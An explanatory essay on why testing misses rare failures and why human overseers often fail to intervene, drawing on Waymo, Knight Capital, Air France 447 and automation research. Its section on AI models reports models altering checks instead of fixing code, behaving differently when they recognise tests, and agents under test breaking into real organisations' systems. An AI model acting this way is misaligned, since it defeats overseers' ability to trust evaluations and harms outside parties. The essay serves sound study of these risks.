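A well-known situation can still be too rare in a test to affect the results. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) disclosed that on faster roads the company's cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Two months later, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) disclosed that they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Floods and roadworks are foreseeable, but how often a car encounters them changes with the season, the city and the routes its operator adds. A failure rate measured in one place and year may therefore be wrong for another.

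Before it had a finished repair for the flooding problem, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Narrowing the operating domain in this way brings the conditions of use closer to those in which the evidence is good, but the company has to know which conditions to exclude.

Software updates cause a different problem, because the system on the road is no longer the one that was tested. NHTSA's *Investigation*, which opened an inquiry into Waymo in October 2025, noted that the company's cars had passed 100 million miles by that July. Then, on 20 August, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behavior.

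American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is out. After the August release, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove past the bus while children could still be getting on or off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on. The 100 million earlier miles could not have exposed this fault, because it came from the old feature interacting with new code.

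Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October, and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It had counted 12 citations and no collisions.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports a complaint from the school district in Austin, Texas, that five of the 19 violations it had documented came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but that cannot explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan,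 whose role was to help with difficult cases, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant mistakenly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix clearly did not prevent every violation, but it may still have prevented many. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete. Almost a year had passed since then, and the fleet had roughly doubled its weekly mileage in that time. Even if the fix had prevented three-quarters of the violations, most of the total could still have come after it.

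Waymo and its critics also disagree about whether its cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Its safety chief claimed that they are better, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* roughly estimates that they are perhaps ten times worse. The answer depends on how often each kind of driver meets a stopped school bus, which a count of violations does not include. Either way, a good injury record does not guarantee that the cars follow every traffic law.

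### People and machines that adapt

A few driverless test cars have little effect on how other road users behave, but once thousands are in service, people learn what to expect from them. If pedestrians find that the cars always give way, more people may step into the road, and the cars will have to brake hard more often than they did in testing. The size of this effect is hard to predict.

Adaptation is easier to see in share trading, because rivals can profit from it. Suppose a firm tests a trading program on last year's prices and it makes money. The program's own orders had no effect on those prices. If it then buys the same share every afternoon in real trading, other firms' programs can buy first and sell to it at a higher price. Testing it on ten more years of old prices would not reveal this problem, because nobody was responding to the program in those years either.

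Copies of one system can also get in each other's way. Koopman mentions mass strandings of Cruise cars, which blocked traffic in San Francisco. Ten cars stalling together can close a street, which is a bigger problem than one stalled test car holding up the drivers behind it.

### Requirements that were wrong

Testers compare what a system does with what its designers asked for. If the designers asked for the wrong thing, the system can pass every test and still cause harm. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they actually specify. They expect this gap to grow as people hand more decisions to machines, because machines lack a human decision-maker's understanding of context.

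Requiring a car to pull over after a collision is sensible if two cars have scraped each other in a busy street, but dangerous if there is a person under the car. Engineers call the stopped state that this manoeuvre aims for a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. He suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to favour getting out of the way. Waymo's requirement not to obstruct buses was also reasonable. The company's fix changed the priorities so that staying still for a school bus now comes before keeping out of other vehicles' way.

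If a requirement is wrong, more tests against it will only produce more passes. People are more likely to find the mistake if they judge the system's behaviour by its purpose, as the Austin school district did when it reviewed footage from its buses and saw cars driving past children.

### AI models and agents

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are even harder to test under realistic conditions. A car's makers can at least try to describe the conditions it is designed to drive in, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot, or everything an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may come across on the internet.

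The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, describes the abilities of these models as "jagged". At the time, leading models could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture. A good result on one task is therefore a poor guide to performance on another, even one that looks easier. Developers also keep improving models after their initial training and let them use more computing power on each answer, so the version people use may be more capable than the one testers evaluated.

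Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable safety testing before release has become harder for two further reasons. Models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, for example by altering the checks on a program instead of repairing it. They also distinguish tests from real use more often. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

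Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Its engineers programmed this deliberately, but an AI model can develop the same pattern in training without anyone intending it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that signs of a model recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They looked for these signs in the reasoning the model writes before it answers, so the true figure could be higher if the model sometimes recognised a test without writing about it. Other runs and models may differ. The two organisations also found that models were less likely to take covert, forbidden actions when their reasoning showed awareness of a test, which is evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour.

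Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 99%, they will measure 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low. Running a million more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in that figure.

Testers should learn more about what an agent would do in real use if they give it realistic tools and internet access, but it can then do more damage if it gets out of the test environment. To find out whether an agent can break into computers, for example, they have to let it try. The barriers around a test can fail, like any other safeguard. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, each reported that agents under test had broken into the systems of real organisations.

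### What other methods add

Simulation makes rare situations easier to study. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its old driving data and simulating similar collisions. It used the results to estimate how often such a crash could recur, which it could never have done from its own road miles. But a simulation is informative only if it includes whatever matters in the real world. In the crash, the car's own body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors. A simulator that fed the software her exact position would have missed part of the problem. Programmers can vary scenarios at random to look for surprises, but only in the ways they have thought to include, and Cruise evidently didn't look closely at this scenario until a real crash happened.

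Engineers can use a formal mathematical proof to establish that a program has some property for every possible input, including inputs that testers never tried. They might prove, for example, that a car never passes a school bus while its software registers the bus's signals as active. Even if such a proof had been correct in Austin on 12 January, the car would still have driven past the bus, because a person had told it that the signals were off. A proof assumes that the property is the right one to demand and that the program's information about the world is accurate. These assumptions are hard to justify for a car that uses machine learning to find pedestrians, because nobody can write down an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

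A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers can combine road tests, simulations and proofs in it, and they have to write down their assumptions, so a reviewer can dispute them. According to Burton and McDermid, such an argument can fail because the evidence is weak, the reasoning is incomplete or the overall claim is inappropriate, and a sound argument can go out of date. If Waymo had based a safety case on its first 100 million miles, it should have reopened the case with the August release. The method depends on people finding the assumptions that matter and questioning them in time, which did not happen with Boeing's assumption that pilots of its 737 MAX airliner would respond to a fault within seconds.

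In a staged release, a developer puts a new system or version into limited use first and expands if all goes well. This limits the harm from undiscovered hazards and replaces guesses about real conditions with experience of them. The approach depends on serious problems showing up while use is still limited. Suppose a company's fleet drives two million miles a week, and the company tries an update on 1% of it for a week. The trial covers 20,000 miles, which gives it a 2% chance of exposing a fault that appears once in a million miles. Waymo's August release did not come into broad use until mid-September, and the first known school-bus violation from the fault came after that, on 22 September. A small early stage also cannot reveal problems that occur only in a large fleet, such as cars blocking one another.

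Of these methods, only monitoring after release can find a hazard nobody anticipated under the actual conditions of use. It revealed the school-bus fault, which Waymo finished fixing eight weeks after the first known case. Companies don't need to wait for crashes, because close calls are far more common. In its review of Cruise, closed in an *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved a collision.

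Regulators who rely on monitoring also need companies to report what they see. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. More than 100 of its employees knew about it before the company briefed officials the day after it happened. The law firm Cruise hired to investigate found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the officials. Staff had tried to play the full video, often over a poor connection, and waited for the officials to ask questions. Monitoring also depends on the developer being able to correct the system. A taxi company can update its own cars overnight, but an AI company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

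Some hazards will escape all of these methods, so Burton and McDermid want engineers to build systems that can handle what nobody foresaw. The Cruise car could do this to a small degree. Its software never identified the woman underneath, but it detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car. Without that reaction, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

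## How the chance to intervene limits harm

When testing leaves a hazard undiscovered, a person who can step in may still keep a failure from becoming harm, or keep a small harm from growing. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, a preprint, express this as a formula:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails on a given decision. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. Better testing lowers P(F), while the chance to intervene lowers P(H | F, A) because someone may block a bad output before the system acts on it.

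In a hypothetical example from Srivastava and Sah, a lender's software handles 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each failure that leads to harm costs $50,000. If 85% of the failures lead to harm, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1.275 million a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, the expected loss falls to $225,000. Reviewers who cost $100,000 a month would save about ten times their cost.

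The formula assumes that only a failure of the system can cause harm, so it leaves out any damage that reviewers do by overruling correct decisions. In the example, reviewers prevent 21 harmful decisions a month. If they also wrongly overruled 21 of the software's 970 correct decisions, and each of these errors did as much harm as one they prevented, they would bring no net benefit. The formula also assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation. That would be wrong if a lender tested its software less carefully because it could rely on reviewers.

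### Acting in time

A person can prevent a harm only if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act < time until the harm

The time a person has to intervene must also cover the time the machine takes to respond. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour) and its automation has not detected a lorry standing 100 metres ahead. Hard braking stops the car in about 60 metres. The driver therefore has 40 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing, understand that it won't, and press the brake. Seeing the lorry from further away is of limited help, because nothing looks wrong until the point at which a working system would have started to brake.

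Some harms build up gradually, and stopping them late is still better than not stopping them. For these harms, intervention lowers severity as well as probability. Srivastava and Sah make this point about AI agents, whose mistakes may compound over several actions before anyone detects them.

People also have more time to intervene when a harm can be undone. A bank that pays the wrong person may be able to recover the money the next day. In October 2008, by contrast, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched nose-down off Western Australia because its flight-control program could not handle false sensor readings that spiked repeatedly, 1.2 seconds apart. The pilots could limit further harm but could not reverse the injuries. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* describes how they regained control and made an emergency landing, after which 14 people had to be flown to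 hospital.

The flaw was the kind of residual risk that testing rarely finds. Australian investigators reported in the ATSB's *In-flight upset* that it had affected an aircraft's flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, within the limit that certification allowed for a fault of this severity. They thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse, so it is hard to say how much harm the pilots prevented.

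### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made millions of unwanted trades while its staff tried to work out why. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

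The trades came from a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

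In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and Knight did not have a second technician check the work. Knight had installed the code in stages from 27 July, but customers could not use the exchange's programme until it started, so the stages could not have revealed much.

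At about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies.

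Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account as soon as trading opened. But the account held shares from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool did not display the firm's limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

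Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it owed but did not own. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced a pre-tax loss of about $440 million the next day, while the SEC puts the loss at more than $460 million. The company needed $400 million from investors to survive.

The problem was detected quickly once trading began, but diagnosis was slow and at least one action made matters worse. Technicians could have stopped the unwanted positions from growing by disconnecting the router, even without a diagnosis, and the SEC criticised Knight for not giving them clear guidance on when to do so. Knight had also had easier opportunities to intervene earlier. The SEC thought that either a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the whole episode.

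Exchanges could in principle have undone the trades. They had done this after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Shares in the brewer Boston Beer, for example, fell from $56 to one cent and then rebounded. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010) reported that the exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash.

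Knight got much less relief. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to The TRADE. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, refused to go beyond the existing rules. She argues in Financial Planning's *Schapiro* that there was no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's mistakes across the market. Cancelling a trade rescues one party at the expense of the other, who may have done nothing wrong. The rules may therefore make a financial loss irreversible even when reversing it is technically easy.

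### Comparing oversight with testing

Srivastava and Sah use Knight to compare what oversight and testing might have saved. They assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million and that a failure had a 90% chance of becoming harm. Setting the formula equal to the $440 million loss gives a failure probability of 440 / (0.9 × 500), or about 0.98. They then improve oversight and testing separately. The bottom row of this table combines the two by simple multiplication:

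| Scenario | Chance of failure | Chance that a failure becomes harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0.98 | 0.9 | $440 million |
| Better oversight: a five-minute halt trigger and human approval of unusual orders | 0.98 | 0.15 | $74 million |
| Better testing: trial installations, gradual release and a way to undo changes | 0.1 | 0.9 | $45 million |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.15 | $7.5 million |

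Testing does better than oversight here, even though Srivastava and Sah believe that organisations tend to spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight. But the table can't show which was the better investment for Knight, because the improved probabilities of 0.15 and 0.1 are assumptions. If the assumed failure probability after testing were a less optimistic 0.2, the expected loss would be $90 million and oversight would do better.

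Srivastava and Sah infer the starting figure of 0.98 from one event, so it is not a measurement either. They treat the loss that occurred as if it were the average over many installations. If that figure were right, nearly every installation of this kind would have ended in disaster. The same calculation with the SEC's figure of $460 million gives an impossible probability of 1.02. The example illustrates how the formula works, and Srivastava and Sah leave testing it on real data to later research.

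The oversight scenario also shows that the formula's factors are hard to separate. A halt after five minutes would have reduced the size of the harm at Knight but not its likelihood, since the router was already making bad trades. Popper (2012), writing in the *New York Times*, put the cost at about $10 million a minute, which suggests a loss of around $50 million for five minutes. This is a rough estimate, because the loss may not have grown evenly.

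### When a person and a machine make the same mistakes

Combining the two improvements gives an expected loss of $7.5 million only if better testing doesn't change how easily people notice the remaining failures. Testers probably find the obvious failures first, so the ones they miss may be harder for an overseer to spot. If half of those failures caused harm, instead of 15%, the expected loss would be $25 million.

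The same difficulty arises whenever a person checks a machine's work. Suppose software that reads medical scans makes one error per 10,000 scans, and a radiologist catches 90% of the errors. One error per 100,000 scans then gets through. But if the software's errors fall on scans that are also hard for people, the radiologist may catch only half of them. In that case one error per 20,000 scans gets through, five times as many.

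A hospital could easily measure the wrong catch rate. Suppose that 1% of scans are hard and that the software errs only on those. The radiologist would miss half of the errors in hard scans but just under 10% of errors in easy ones. If the hospital tests the radiologist by planting errors in randomly chosen scans, nearly all of those scans will be easy, so it will measure a catch rate of about 90%. That rate is accurate for the planted errors, but the radiologist catches only half of the software's real ones.

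Let m be the machine's chance of making an error on a particular case, and h the person's chance of missing it. Over all cases,

chance that an error gets through = (average m × average h) + covariance of m and h

The covariance measures how far m and h rise and fall together. It is zero if the cases that are hard for the machine are no harder than others for the person, and the averages of m and h can be multiplied only then to find how often both safeguards fail. In the hospital, multiplying the averages gives one missed error in 100,000 scans, and the covariance adds another four.

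Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about computer programs in their work on very high reliability. Engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write different versions of a program, hoping that when one version fails, the others will outvote it. But some inputs are difficult for every team, so the versions tend to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never speak to each other.

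The covariance can also be negative, which makes a reviewer more useful than one would estimate by multiplying the two error rates. This happens when the machine's mistakes are obvious to people, as when an AI model miscounts the objects in a picture. If the software's errors were this obvious and the radiologist caught 99% of them, only one in a million scans would leave the hospital with an undetected error. To find out whether the covariance is positive or negative, a hospital has to test its radiologists on errors the software really makes.

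### Trading halts

Automatic trading halts give people more time. Software detects sudden price movements and stops trading, because those steps have to be fast. While prices stand still, people can do the slower work of finding out what is going on.

During the flash crash, one such halt stopped trading in the E-Mini, a widely traded contract on the future value of the S&P 500 share index. The exchange's system paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. The price was 1,056.75 when trading resumed and reached 1,097 within three minutes, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010) for CME Group, the exchange's owner. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders.

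CME has an interest in defending its own safeguard, but the regulators' findings support its account. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises their finding that selling pressure eased and buyers returned after the pause. A fund manager's selling program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, carried on until 2:51, and the market recovered without anyone having to stop the program.

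This is encouraging evidence that a pause helps, though it comes from a single afternoon and nobody knows what prices would have done without one. It is weaker evidence that human judgment helps, because few people can assess a market in five seconds. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

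US exchanges now use longer halts as well. The SEC explains that each stock must trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The exchange can add another five if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, according to *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from the brokers' regulator, FINRA. A one-day fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. halts the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time closes it for the day.

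Trading halts for individual stocks already existed when Knight's router malfunctioned. In *SEC* (2012), a news item from the law firm CMS, Schapiro says they helped limit the effect on the market. The halts were less useful to Knight, because they responded to price movements and many of its unwanted trades moved prices only a little. The SEC links Knight's trading to price changes of more than 10% in just 37 of the 154 stocks.

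An automatic stop inside the firm could have worked much faster. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. After the incident, trading firms proposed "kill switches" that would let an exchange cut off a malfunctioning firm.

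A false alarm that halts trading can be expensive for a firm, but stopping usually puts no one in danger. Pilots cannot pause an aircraft in mid-air, so they have to diagnose a fault while they keep flying.

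## Why people often fail to intervene

The crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over from the autopilot on 1 June 2009. Their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to do when the readings became unreliable, and left two co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain was resting. The probes were working again within about a minute. The aircraft would probably have flown on safely if the pilots had kept its nose and engine power roughly where they were. Instead, one of them pulled the nose up until the wings could no longer produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on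 board died. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had practised hand-flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

These pilots had full authority to intervene, working controls and several minutes to use them. Many researchers think such failures are a predictable result of having a machine do the normal work and leaving a person to handle emergencies. If they are right, the case for human control often relies on someone who will be unable to help.

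### The hardest tasks and the least practice

The best-known version of this argument is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). It is mainly about process plants, where operators monitor temperatures, pressures and flows from a control room. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks usually include dealing with situations the automation can't handle.

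Physical skill fades without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas beginners overshoot one way and then the other. An experienced operator who has spent years watching the automation may have become a beginner again. After taking over, they can't easily tell whether the process is swinging because of the original fault or their own clumsy corrections. They also need more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong when they take over.

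Knowledge fades in a similar way. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. The same could happen with cars, because most people who now use driving automation learned to drive without it, but their children may not.

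An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm has no time to do this.

Bainbridge argues that it is odd to install a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions as they happen. She calls this "an impossible task", which is too strong as a general rule because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A passenger who couldn't plan a route across a city can still see that the car is heading for a flooded street. But her description fits cases where the reviewer can judge a result only by redoing the whole task, less well than the machine.

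Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments and did not measure how often operators fail. She expected people to keep a substantial role in automated systems and did not conclude that designers should remove them. She thought operators were impressive problem solvers when they have time, but doubted what they could do in a hurry and out of practice. She points out that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little experience of trouble in normal work.

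### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare problems. But the alarm can also fail, and an operator who has seen a system work properly for months is unlikely to check for that. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

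Automation can also hide the early signs of a fault. Suppose a tank springs a small leak, and a controller opens the inlet a little to keep the level steady. As the leak grows, the controller opens the inlet further. The level looks normal until the inlet is fully open, and then it drops quickly. An operator filling the tank by hand would have noticed much earlier that it needed more and more water.

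An overseer who has to approve each action faces much the same difficulty if nearly every action is harmless. If a programmer's software agent asks for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 would do damage, the programmer sees a harmful request about once every ten working days. If a proper check takes a minute, catching each harmful request takes nearly 17 hours of checking. Many people would soon start approving requests after a glance, and they would be right 999 times out of 1,000. If the agent improves until only one request in 10,000 is harmful, catching each one takes about 167 hours. People therefore have less reason to check a safer agent, and a log of several thousand approvals is poor evidence that anyone thought about them.

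How badly attention suffers depends on what else the person is doing. According to Bainbridge, manual operators notice odd behaviour in the instruments they use for their own part of the work, but may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in other instruments. Drivers of partly automated cars still have a reason to watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on these drivers' workload and glances away from the road as mixed. However, averages are a poor guide to the worst moments. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was looking away from the road shortly before the crash.

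### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The crew of Asiana flight 214 lost it when they wrongly thought the automatic throttle was controlling their speed. Many researchers suspect that people lose situation awareness more easily as machines do more for them, and then cope worse when the machine fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

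Several of them had tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as higher in degree if it covered later stages of a task, such as deciding as well as analysing, or if it did more within a stage. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the results within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improved with more automation and −1 if it always got worse.

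While the automation worked, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments. In nine experiments, the automation also broke down completely and people had to do its task by hand. The average correlation was then −0.34, so people generally did worse if they had previously had more help. For situation awareness, the average correlation with the degree of automation was −0.29. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five pointed to a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

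Both sides of the trade-off were stronger in six experiments that compared a system that only gathers or analyses information with one that also recommends or takes actions. The correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This makes sense if people keep track of a situation better when they have to choose what to do about it. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weakly supported.

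The lumberjack effect is not by itself a reason to automate less. A rank correlation shows the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. If automation prevents ten crashes in routine driving for every one it causes by leaving a driver unprepared, it still reduces crashes overall. Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to deal with. In another, pilots handling an emergency in their aircraft planned in more depth when the autopilot was flying.

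In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether the pattern holds for professionals by putting licensed nuclear operators in a full power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with a computer aid that did varying amounts of the work. When the aid did more of the work, the crews handled failures no worse and their situation awareness improved.

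Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, a valve would not close but the computer aid kept working, and a better aid should help people deal with a broken valve. Wickens and colleagues also object that the measure of situation awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current values of those readings. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

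The reply is convincing about what the nuclear study did not test, but it does not supply the missing evidence. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect carries over to complex professional work. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can extrapolate from laboratory data to predict performance in them. If they are right, a designer can't use the student experiments to predict disaster in a control room, but also has no good grounds for confidence that one won't happen.

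*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review, found that drivers who did other things while either system was on were less aware of the situation than people driving manually. Drivers of highly automated cars have much more opportunity to do other things than drivers using adaptive cruise control.

### Taking over within seconds

A driver who has been doing something else needs time to return to driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that measured this time. Each study timed drivers from a request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard, until they braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown,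 so its result does not show that people need 20 seconds.

Many studies also compared two conditions directly:

| Condition | Effect on the average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having had one's eyes closed, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Having more time before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
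| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time in an experiment | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for audible requests come from five or fewer studies each.

At 67 miles an hour, a car travels about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds. In the earlier example, the car had not detected a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead, and the driver had only 1.3 seconds to start braking. Even in the most urgent situations that Zhang and colleagues examined, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over.

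Average takeover times probably make takeover look safer than it is, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers and the studies left out anyone who didn't respond at all. Drivers can also react quickly but badly. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the quality of takeovers, but they mention several studies in which drivers who were short of time responded fast and then braked or steered dangerously. The pilot of Air France 447 also took the controls promptly but then handled the plane badly.

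Other features of the studies may exaggerate the delay. Nearly all of them used simulators, where drivers know they can't get hurt and may not hurry. Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. Someone with ten seconds to spare may sensibly check the mirrors first, so takeover times partly reflect choice rather than the limits of human ability.

Drivers' improvement on a second attempt suggests that practice helps. It also means that experiments in which each driver takes over several times overestimate how well drivers would respond to their first takeover request after a year of uneventful commuting. Bainbridge did not think practice would be enough for failures that develop within a few seconds. She wanted a reliable automatic response to these, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should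 build the plant.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine despite other evidence that it is wrong. People may follow its bad advice or overlook a problem because no alarm has gone off.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an incoming anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, a Patriot killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

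The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had little information apart from the system's classification of the aircraft as a missile. If that classification had been correct, the missile would have been heading for their own radar. Deferring to the machine in that position isn't foolish, because a person who has a minute to decide and no independent way to identify what is on the screen can add very little to the decision.

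People sometimes overrule a machine, and this can also do harm. Bainbridge cites a study in which people left most decisions to the computer when they had little to do but overrode it much more often when they were busy. In another study, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

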